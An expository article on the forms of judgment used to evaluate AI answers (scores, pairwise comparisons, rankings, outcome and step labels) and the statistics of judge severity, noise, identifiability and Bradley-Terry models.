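# Scores, comparisons, rankings, outcome labels and step labels: what each kind of judgment can measure

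## Five kinds of judgment and what each one records

Developers of AI systems often cannot directly measure how good an answer is, so they rely on judges. A judge is a person or an AI model that reads a piece of work and records an opinion of it. Developers use these records to compare systems, select training data, and train reward models, which learn to predict a judge's opinions and can then replace the judge when there are too many answers to read.

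A judgment usually takes one of five forms. In the definitions below, an *item* is the thing being judged, usually one answer to one prompt.

- A *pointwise score* is a grade for one item on its own.
- A *pairwise comparison* is a choice of the better of two items, with or without the option of a tie.
- A *listwise ranking* is an ordering of three or more items in a single judgment.
- An *outcome label* is one verdict on the final result of a piece of work.
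- A *process label* is a verdict on a single step of the work. The full sequence of steps is the *trace*.

Each of these kinds of judgment lets an analyst work out some quantities but not others, no matter how many judgments of that kind they collect.

### One problem, three answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling interface with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14.

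Suppose three answers start with the same two correct steps: call the numerator x, so that the denominator is 3x − 7, and then cross-multiply to get 5x = 2(3x − 7). The answers differ after that.

- A continues with 5x = 6x − 14 and concludes x = 14.
- B continues with 5x = 6x + 14, a sign error, and concludes x = 14, which takes a further sign error. The two slips cancel.
- C continues with 5x = 6x − 7, having forgotten to double the 7, and concludes x = 7. That last step is a correct solution of the wrong equation.

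Here is what a judge might write down in each format.

| Format | Record for A, B and C | Possible values of one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score, 1 to 9 | 8, 5, 3 | 9 |
| Pairwise comparison | A over B, B over C, A over C | 2, or 3 with ties |
| Listwise ranking | A, then B, then C | 6 |
| Outcome label | pass, pass, fail | 2 |
| Process labels, four steps | ✓✓✓✓, ✓✓✗✗, ✓✓✗✓ | 16 for the whole row |

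A and B get the same outcome label because both end in 14. The step marks distinguish them, but counting crosses would put C (one error) ahead of B (two errors), which reverses their order in the ranking. The table contains no mistakes, and the orders differ because the judge who ranked the answers gave B credit for the right number, which the step marks don't record.

Step marks also depend on a convention. The row for C treats each step as right or wrong given what came before it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, instead asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, and counted that step and every later one as incorrect. Under their rule, C's row becomes ✓✓✗✗, the same as B's, and a four-step trace has only five possible records (a first mistake at one of four places, or none). Lightman and colleagues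 allowed a neutral mark for ambiguous steps. Some work uses the mark to record the step's value, which is the chance that a given solver continuing from that step reaches a correct result.

### Two separate choices

The five formats differ in how many items one judgment covers and which part of the work it covers. Their names come from two fields, each of which dealt with only one of these differences.

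"Pointwise", "pairwise" and "listwise" come from learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that trains search engines to order documents. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, gave the name "pairwise approach" to existing methods that trained on pairs of objects, and proposed a "listwise approach" that trained on whole lists. A year later Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, sorted the field's methods under all three names. (The survey *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021) credits the division to a 2009 work by Liu, but the three names already stand together in the 2008 paper.)

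In that field, the words described what an algorithm trained on, which could differ from what a human assessor wrote down. An assessor could grade documents one at a time, and an engineer could later turn the grades into pairs. Xia and colleagues' report that listwise methods usually do better is therefore a finding about training algorithms, not evidence that a judge who orders a list is more reliable than one who compares two items. The same names are now used for the judgments themselves. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses them for an AI judge that evaluates one, two or many responses at a time, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes the same three forms as standard in earlier work.

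The terms "outcome" and "process" come from research on supervising models that reason in several steps. Uesato and colleagues call an approach outcome-based if it supervises the final result and process-based if it supervises each step. They trace this distinction to blog posts by Stuhlmüller and Byun and to informal discussion.

Because the choices are separate, every combination is possible:

| | Whole answer or final result | Single step |
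|---|---|---|
| One item | score, outcome label | process label |
| Two items | which answer is better | which of two next steps is better |
| Three or more | ranking of answers | ranking of candidate next steps |

Several of the less familiar cells have uses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) treats pairwise preferences between whole traces as an extension of outcome supervision. In one of the training methods of Uesato and colleagues, the system generated 96 candidates for the next step, a reward model scored each one, and the system continued from the candidate with the highest score. That amounts to a choice among many steps, though each judgment is a single score.

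In practice, the boundaries between these kinds of judgment are less clear. A score for a whole answer can depend heavily on its steps. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges grade one student solution at a time against a rubric, and the grade is sensitive to missing intermediate steps. The word "pairwise" can also mislead. Wang and colleagues distinguish pairwise ranking, where the judge names the better text, from pairwise scoring, where the judge sees both texts together and gives each a number. *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by classifying judgments both by the number of candidates and by whether the output is a score, a ranking or a selection. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), however, groups human scores and correctness labels together as "pointwise". Because a format's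 name often specifies only what the judge saw or only what the judge recorded, a reader has to check both to know what a dataset can support.

### Observations, models and latent quality

Analyzing any format starts with its *set of possible observations*, which contains every result a judgment could have. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) represents a pairwise judgment as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of two labels. For a ranking of n items, the set contains every possible ordering, so there are 6 for three items and 120 for five.

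With an AI judge, the analyst can partly control how large this set is. A language model assigns a probability to every score before it outputs one, and the analyst can keep only the most likely score or the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues tried both on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer, scoring each answer separately from 1 to 9. When they kept only the most likely score and asked for no written reasoning, 17% of pairs were tied with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing the means of the two distributions identified the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, where guessing gives 50%. In many of these pairs, then, keeping only the most likely score discarded a usable preference.

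Next comes a *probability model*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation given some unknown numbers. Most models of judgment assume that each item has a *latent quality*, an unobserved number that judgments reflect with noise. Let A, B and C have latent qualities 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. A simple model for scores is then

score = latent quality + random error,

so that repeated scores for B scatter around 0.4 (on a scale that allows such numbers). For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two latent qualities into a probability of winning, and the Plackett-Luce model does similar work for rankings.

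The *estimand* is the quantity that the data are meant to estimate. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) separates the estimand, "what we are trying to learn", from the observations, "what we know". The separation is useful because one set of judgments can serve several estimands but may be adequate for only some of them. For B alone, an analyst might want to know the latent quality (0.4), the gap to A (0.6), whether the final number is right (yes) or whether the reasoning is sound (no).

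### Identifiability

An estimand is *identifiable* if two different values of it never produce the same distribution of observations, so that enough data would determine it. Basse and Bojinov credit the term to Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished problems caused by a finite sample from limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, add that identifiability is a property of the probability model, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable estimand identifiable.

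In the simplest case, data cannot determine two unknowns, a and b, because they affect the data only through a + b. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) gives the example of a quantity that grows at the rate a + b, where the growth curve determines the sum but not a. Outcome supervision has the same structure in the formal version of Jia and colleagues, where process data contain a reward for every step and outcome data contain only the total. If the rewards for two steps total 1.0, they might be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.8, and further observations of the same total would not show which.

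Totals from different combinations of steps can help determine each step's value when more totals from the same combination cannot. For example, if an analyst sees the totals a + b, b + c and a + c for three steps a, b and c, the three equations determine the value of each step.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example that closely fits pass-or-fail judgments. A program draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is above zero. Similarly, a judge might form a normally distributed impression of B, centred on B's latent quality with some spread, and pass B if the impression is above zero. B passes 65.5% of the time with quality 0.4 and spread 1, and equally often with quality 0.8 and spread 2. The verdicts determine only the ratio of quality to spread, which is 0.4 in both cases. Analysts commonly set the spread to 1, which is harmless as long as nobody reads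 the resulting number as a measurement of quality alone.

### Ordinal and interval scales

On an *ordinal* scale, such as a ranking, only the order of the values has meaning. On an *interval* scale the differences also have meaning, and only the zero point and the unit are set by convention. The latent qualities of A, B and C are on an interval scale, with two equal gaps of 0.6. The judge in the example scored them 8, 5 and 3, with gaps of 3 and 2, so this judge's points are not equal units of quality.

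This matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose one system's answers score 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and another's score 2 and 3. The first system leads by 3.0 to 2.5. If the five grades are relabelled 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which keeps their order, the second system leads by 4.5 to 4.0. If the grades are only ordinal, neither labelling is more correct, so the data do not determine which system has the higher average.

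### Noise, bias and dependence

*Noise* is error that varies from one judgment to the next and averages out, while *bias* is error that remains after averaging. Suppose a judge scores A, whose latent quality is 1.0, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.05, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.005. If the judge is also lenient by 0.3 (measurement researchers call this kind of bias *judge severity*), the average approaches 1.3 instead of 1.0. Collecting more scores reduces the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged.

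Raters who mark the same trace often disagree. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions with correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. For one of their models, 7.9% of these solutions counted as having a faulty step if both raters had to flag an error, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, and some may arise because some raters are consistently stricter than others.

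Whether an error counts as bias depends on the estimand. An automatic check of the final answer passes B every time, which is correct if the estimand is whether the number is right but wrong if it is whether the reasoning is sound. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the automatic grading behind their own outcome labels. In the best earlier system for which Uesato and colleagues give a figure, 14.0% of the answers with a correct final number had at least one incorrect step. Their own best system reduced this to 3.4%.

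Changing how judgments are collected can remove some biases. AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the two results. Averaging cancels the bias to the extent that it is equal and opposite in the two orders.

Dependence between judgments is harder to spot. Judgments of the same item can share an error, and then they carry less information than the same number of independent judgments. A judge who overlooks C's slip may prefer C to both A and B, so one oversight causes two wrong comparisons. *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* describes the same problem in pairs that engineers build from grades, where one noisy grade mislabels several pairs.

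The cost can be large. Take 100 scores of A with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let every two of them have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their average is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 / 100 ≈ 0.077,

which gives a standard error of about 0.28 in place of 0.05. Those 100 scores are worth little more than three independent ones. With unlimited scores the standard error would still be about 0.27.

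A shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, because it moves every score of A in the same direction, just as a different latent quality would. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) takes this situation, in which normal observations all have the same pairwise correlation, as its guiding example of a parameter that meets the classical definition of identifiability but that an analyst cannot learn from the observed data. The correlation does change the distribution of a whole batch of scores, but the analyst has only one batch for A. To tell a good answer from one that misleads all its judges in the same way, the analyst needs information from outside the batch, such as a proof that A is correct.

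## Scores for single items

A useful model of a pointwise score extends quality plus noise with two more terms, one for the prompt and one for the judge:

score = item quality + prompt effect − judge severity + noise.

The prompt effect is how much higher answers to one prompt tend to score than answers to others, perhaps because the prompt is easy. Severity is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one.

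Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated how much each term matters. Twelve AI judges scored 977 student essays written for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each judge scored every essay three times, and the variance of the scores split up like this:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
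| Prompts | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular prompts | 1.0% |
| Repeated scores from the same judge | 7.8% |

The additive model has no term for disagreement about particular essays or prompts, which makes up about 15% of the variance here. An analyst with one score per judge would probably count this disagreement as noise, but averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't reduce it, because repetition reduces only the variance in the last row.

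Separating the effects of essays and prompts also requires an assumption, because each essay answers only one prompt. A low average for a prompt could mean that the prompt was hard or that the group of writers was weak. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, gives the example of two groups of people who perform different tasks and get different ratings. It is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the groups or the tasks differ unless some people perform both tasks.

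### Levels, pass rates and changes over time

A score places a single item on a scale, so an analyst can report that an answer earned 7 out of 10, that 80% of answers reached a pass mark, that this month's average was higher than last month's, or that an answer about tax law was better than one about cookery. All four claims require a 7 to mean the same thing whenever it appears.

Scores for the same work often shift when the judge model changes. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average score of the same essays fell by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. A school that made this change between two years would see a large apparent decline even if the writing had stayed the same. All five model changes in the study changed how severely the judge scored, the smallest by 19 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both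 versions would detect each of the four larger shifts with a probability of at least 0.86, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

Pass rates are just as easily distorted. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing on the human scores.

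The numerical range of a rating scale also affects the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only this range and found that, after conversion to a common scale, a shifted range lowered results by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and by 5.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

### Severity and shared items

Suppose judge 1 scores essays W and X, and judge 2 scores essays Y and Z. Ignore noise and prompt effects.

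| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's scores | 7 | 5 | | |
| Judge 2's scores | | | 6 | 4 |
| Qualities if both judges have severity 0 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Qualities if judge 2 has severity 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Both sets of qualities reproduce all four scores exactly, but W is the best essay in one set and Y in the other. Scoring more essays in the same way would not show which set is right, because an analyst can always add the same amount to judge 2's severity and to the quality of every essay judge 2 scored without changing the predicted scores. Anyone who compares the raw scores assumes that the judges are equally severe.

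Now suppose judge 2 also scores X and gives it a 3. Judge 1 gave X a 5, so judge 2 is stricter by 2 points and Y is the best essay. Without noise, one shared item is enough to measure this gap in severity. If every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.71 with one shared item and 0.14 with 25.

Shared items determine only differences in severity. Adding 1 to both severities and to all four qualities leaves every score unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average human score.

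Two judges can also be linked indirectly, through a third judge who shares items with both. Linacre describes an exam with 32 examinees, three essays each and 12 judges. Having every judge read every essay takes 1,152 ratings. A plan with 180 ratings still connects everyone, and so does one with 96, in which only one judge reads each essay. In the smallest plan, the examinees link the judges, because each examinee's three essays go to different judges. That link assumes that an examinee has the same level of ability across the essays, and the estimates are imprecise.

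Missing connections between examiners are easy to overlook. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for doctors in the UK. The full data connected all the examiners, but when two consecutive sittings were taken alone, their examiners fell into 19 separate groups. The software still produces an estimate for every examiner in such cases. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that the program reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions, so only estimates within the same group can be compared.

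If nobody can collect more ratings but the items were assigned to judges at random, the analyst can assume that the judges' items have the same average quality and attribute the difference in average scores to severity. This correction is weaker than one based on overlap, where judges rate some of the same items. Without either overlap or random assignment, a result can depend on which judge happens to do the rating, as the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) points out.

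An item's score can depend heavily on which AI judge scores it. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219. The human reference is a doubtful zero point because the scores came from practice platforms that documented little about their raters, but this doesn't affect the spread between judges. In a second collection of essays, written in English, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale. The standard deviation of severity among the AI judges was 8 to 15 times the value estimated from the human pairs.

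Calibrating the judges by subtracting each one's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the root-mean-square error only from 191 points to 160. This correction removes a judge's overall severity but leaves disagreement about particular essays. Severity may also vary with essay quality, which a single correction per judge would not account for. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively harsher on better essays, and on one set they were relatively harsher on worse ones.

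### Grades as ordered categories

The additive model treats a score as a point on a continuous scale, but a judge using grades 1 to 5 has only five options. *Threshold models* extend the pass-or-fail example: several thresholds divide the judge's impression into bands, one for each grade. In the graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies to AI judges,

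P(grade ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − βₖ)).

Here θ is the item's latent quality, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving grade k or higher, and α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good items from bad ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting the probability of grade k + 1 or higher from the probability of grade k or higher gives the probability of exactly grade k.

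Answer B from the algebra problem has quality 0.4. A judge with α = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives it grades 1 to 5 with probabilities of 2%, 12%, 41%, 35% and 10%. A stricter judge has higher thresholds, and a judge who is especially reluctant to give a 5 has an unusually high top threshold. *AGORA* (2026) estimates separate thresholds for each judge, so a judge on a five-point scale needs five parameters (α and four thresholds). As with pass-or-fail verdicts, the origin and unit of θ are conventions, and *AGORA* fixes them by giving latent quality a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

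The many-facet Rasch model gives severity its own term. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, described an early version for human examiners. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted this form to grades of news summaries:

log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

The terms are the summary's quality θ, the judge's severity ρ, the strictness δ of the dimension under judgment (fluency, for instance) and the threshold τ_c between two neighbouring grades. If the right-hand side is zero, the two grades are equally likely, and making the judge stricter by 1 from there makes the lower grade 2.7 times as likely as the higher one. This is the additive model again, applied to log-odds instead of the grade itself. Because all judges share the same thresholds, the model can represent a judge who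 is strict or lenient overall, but not one who tends to avoid a particular grade, such as 5.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to 17 AI judges and eight human raters. The two groups' quality estimates for 1,600 summaries had a rank correlation of 0.37. The sizes of the deviations that the model left unexplained had a rank correlation of only 0.09, so humans and AI judges found different cases hard to grade consistently. With only the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the quality correlation rose to 0.69, but the deviation correlation was still 0.09.

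Fitted thresholds can also show that a scale doesn't work. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten survey questions about hate speech. For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in the wrong order. If moving from grade 3 to 4 requires a higher θ than moving from 4 to 5, then 4 is never the most likely grade. The models still agreed well on the violence question (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), so high agreement is poor evidence that the grades form a usable scale.

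Averaging the codes 1 to 5 assumes equal steps, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Suppose a rubric reserves grade 2 for answers with a serious error, grade 3 for correct answers that are hard to follow, grade 4 for clear ones and grade 5 for clear and complete ones. Two systems get these grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Average, codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average, codes 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 |
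|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System S | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| System T | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3.4 | 4.2 |

S ranks higher when the codes are equally spaced. The second set of codes gives avoiding a serious error more weight than the later improvements, so T ranks higher. The choice between the codes depends on how much an error harms the user, which the grades don't measure.

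Some comparisons avoid this problem. If, for every grade, one system's share of answers at or above that grade is at least as large as the other's, then its average is at least as high under any set of codes that increases with the grade. S and T don't meet this condition, because T has more answers at grade 3 or above and S has more at grade 5. A threshold model can estimate the distances between grades, but the estimates depend on the noise distribution it assumes, and they measure how the judge uses the scale rather than how much an improvement is worth.

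### Scores from AI judges

When grades are coarse, an AI judge's probabilities for the possible scores can distinguish answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 10% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, and gives another a 30% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 10% of an 8. The most likely score (the mode) is 7 for both, but the means are 7.2 and 6.8.

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode in 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and dataset, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them. One dataset was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately without written reasoning, its modes identified the preferred answer 84.0% of the time and its means 88.0%, counting a tie as half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

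Replacing the 9-point scale with a 99-point one cut ties between Llama's modes by almost a third, to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. Asking for reasoning before the score narrowed the distributions, and GPT-4o's average standard deviation dropped from 10% of the scale's length to 4%. It also lowered the accuracy of Llama's means to 72.7%.

Taking a mean treats the score codes as equally spaced, the same assumption that caused problems for S and T. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the order of the scores. It takes the probability that a score drawn for one answer is higher than a score drawn for the other, minus the probability that it is lower. This method reached 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as the means. The spacing of the codes therefore seems to matter little for picking the better of two answers,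 but the test doesn't show whether the means accurately measure how good each answer is on its own.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested ordinary text scores by having twelve judge models score the answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a 10-point scale, two of the stronger judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected.

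When scores cluster, many pairs of answers tie. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5% and reversed GPT-4's order in 7.4%. A 10-point scale cut ties to 27.1% but raised reversals to 11.7%, an increase equal to over a quarter of the drop in ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, matched the average accuracy of the 10-point text scores or beat it by up to 5 percentage points.

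Neither method helps when a judge is confidently wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models that graded the relevance of search results from 0 to 3. On the 2019 data, Qwen-3-8B graded 47% of passages above the human grade and 10% below it. It gave its chosen grade an average probability of 0.976 when it wrongly counted a passage as relevant and 0.977 when it was right. When almost all the probability is on one grade, the mean is nearly the same as the most likely grade.

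AI judges don't always inflate scores, though. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were stricter than the human reference. Turning off random sampling removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, but it moved each judge's average by at most 9 points out of 1000, so it doesn't correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

### Measuring agreement with a reference

Suppose human graders give four answers scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A strict judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an erratic judge gives them 3, 2, 5 and 4. Every score from both judges differs from the human score by one point.

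| Measure | Strict judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (judge minus human) | −1 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |

Pearson correlation ignores any constant shift, so the strict judge gets a perfect correlation. The correlation can also be high across many prompts even when a judge orders answers to the same prompt badly. The *intraclass correlation* estimates the share of variance that comes from real differences between items. Its consistency version ignores a judge's severity, while its absolute-agreement version counts it as error.

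Kappa corrects agreement for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of exact agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. This formula counts a miss by one grade the same as a miss by four, so it loses information when the scale is ordered. Weighted kappa divides the average squared disagreement by its expected value under chance and subtracts the result from 1. For the strict judge, this gives 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Like the absolute intraclass correlation, weighted kappa falls when a judge is strict, but a low value could also come from erratic scoring.

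Only the mean error gives the size and direction of the shift. In Sunkavalli's panel, correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored 147 points too low on average, so someone who picked the judge by correlation would get one of the largest mean errors. *Judge's Verdict* filters judges by correlation first and then checks kappa, which partly guards against this. Comparing agreement on order with agreement on absolute scores can also help locate a problem. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, three AI judges agreed about as poorly on the order of answers as on their absolute scores, so differences in severity could not explain the disagreement.

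Error in points is easier to interpret than a coefficient when people will act on individual scores. On the student maths solutions in *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert score 37.7% of the time and missed by at least two points 28.7% of the time. On a sample of 50, a second human grader matched the expert score 82% of the time and never missed by that much.

An intraclass correlation depends on how much the items vary in quality as well as on the judge's noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each score 50 times and found intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, with a typical noise standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A judge with that much noise would get 0.74 on items whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and 0.41 if the standard deviation were 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026)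 describes an extreme case with KR-20, a related reliability coefficient. The judge's KR-20 was 0.52, and an error-free scorer would have got the same value on those responses.

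## Comparisons of two items

A judge who marks every answer 2 points too low can still tell that A is better than B, because both scores drop by the same amount. Asking only which item is better therefore removes this error, which is one of the largest in scores. The usual models of pairwise comparison assign each item a latent quality, add noise, and use the difference in quality between two items to predict how often one beats the other.

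### From noisy impressions to win probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). A person who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting samples doesn't always prefer the same one, so Thurstone reasoned that the impression a sample makes must vary from one occasion to the next. In his model, the impressions an item makes follow a normal distribution around its latent quality, and the judge prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment.

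Answers A, B and C from the algebra problem have latent qualities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. The judge prefers A to B unless the noise favours B by more than 0.6. If the noise terms have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation r, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)),

where θ is latent quality and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The correlation can have either sign. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, but a very fine sample can also make the one beside it look worse.

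If every pair has its own correlation, each win rate adds an unknown, so the win rates cannot determine the qualities. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every item has the same amount of noise and that the correlation is zero. With a standard deviation of 1 for each item, A beats B with probability Φ(0.6/√2) = 0.664 and beats C with probability 0.802.

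Case V's assumption of equal noise can distort the scale. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, each with 1.5 times the noise of the one before. The second is better than the first by 1 unit and the third is better than the second by 1.5 units, yet in both comparisons the better specimen wins 71% of the time. An analyst who used Case V would conclude that the two gaps were equal. Comparing the first specimen with the third would give only weak evidence of the mistake, because the third wins 84.5% of the time and Case V predicts 86.6%.

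Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry took a different route in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, they began with two items whose "worths" are simply the probabilities of choosing each one, and extended the idea to any number of items:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j),

where π is an item's worth. (Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929.) Writing each worth as e^θ turns this into

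P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j),

with the same function σ that appears in the graded response model. For the three answers,

- P(A beats B) = σ(0.6) = 0.646
- P(B beats C) = σ(0.6) = 0.646
- P(A beats C) = σ(1.2) = 0.769.

The Bradley-Terry model also follows from noisy impressions if the noise instead has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal spread has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is σ. In their derivation the noise comes from differences between annotators, each of whom always gives the same verdict on a given pair, but they note that randomness in each comparison leads to the same formula. A pair's win rate therefore doesn't show whether one judge is inconsistent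 or many consistent judges disagree with each other.

The choice between normal and logistic noise rarely matters in practice. If Thurstone's Case V is rescaled so that A beats B 64.6% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 77.3% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 76.9%. Even if A's win rate against B were known exactly, a difference this small would reach two standard errors only after more than 40,000 comparisons of A and C.

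### Only differences are identifiable

Adding 5 to every quality gives A, B and C values of 6.0, 5.4 and 4.8. The differences are still 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, so all three win probabilities stay the same. Each worth π grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Comparisons among these three answers therefore cannot show whether all are good or all are bad, however many the judge makes.

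Analysts choose the zero point by convention. Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to 1, which gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 here. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the average quality to 0, which gives 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The unit is also a convention, because it comes from the noise. Doubling every quality and every noise standard deviation in Thurstone's model leaves the win probabilities unchanged, as it did with pass-or-fail verdicts.

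### Estimating qualities from wins

Suppose a judge compares each pair of answers 100 times. A beats B 65 times, B beats C 65 times and A beats C 77 times. The *likelihood* of a set of qualities is the probability of these results if those qualities were correct. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

log L = Σ w_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j),

where w_ij is the number of times item i beat item j and the sum covers every ordered pair. The estimates are the qualities that make this sum as large as possible.

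Adding logarithms in this way assumes that verdicts are independent, meaning that once the items' strengths are known, the probability of each verdict doesn't depend on the others (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, 2023). When one oversight affects two comparisons, as C's slip did, the analyst reports smaller standard errors than the data justify.

At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A has 142 wins, B has 100 and C has 58, and the qualities that reproduce these totals are 0.61, 0 and −0.61. Bradley shows that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the totals contain all the information about the qualities, so which opponents an item beat does not affect its estimate, although it does affect how well the model fits.

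A judge doesn't have to compare every pair. Bradley reanalyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons but none between versions 3 and 4. The estimated worths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 in 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%, of comparisons. That prediction relies entirely on how each did against versions 1 and 2.

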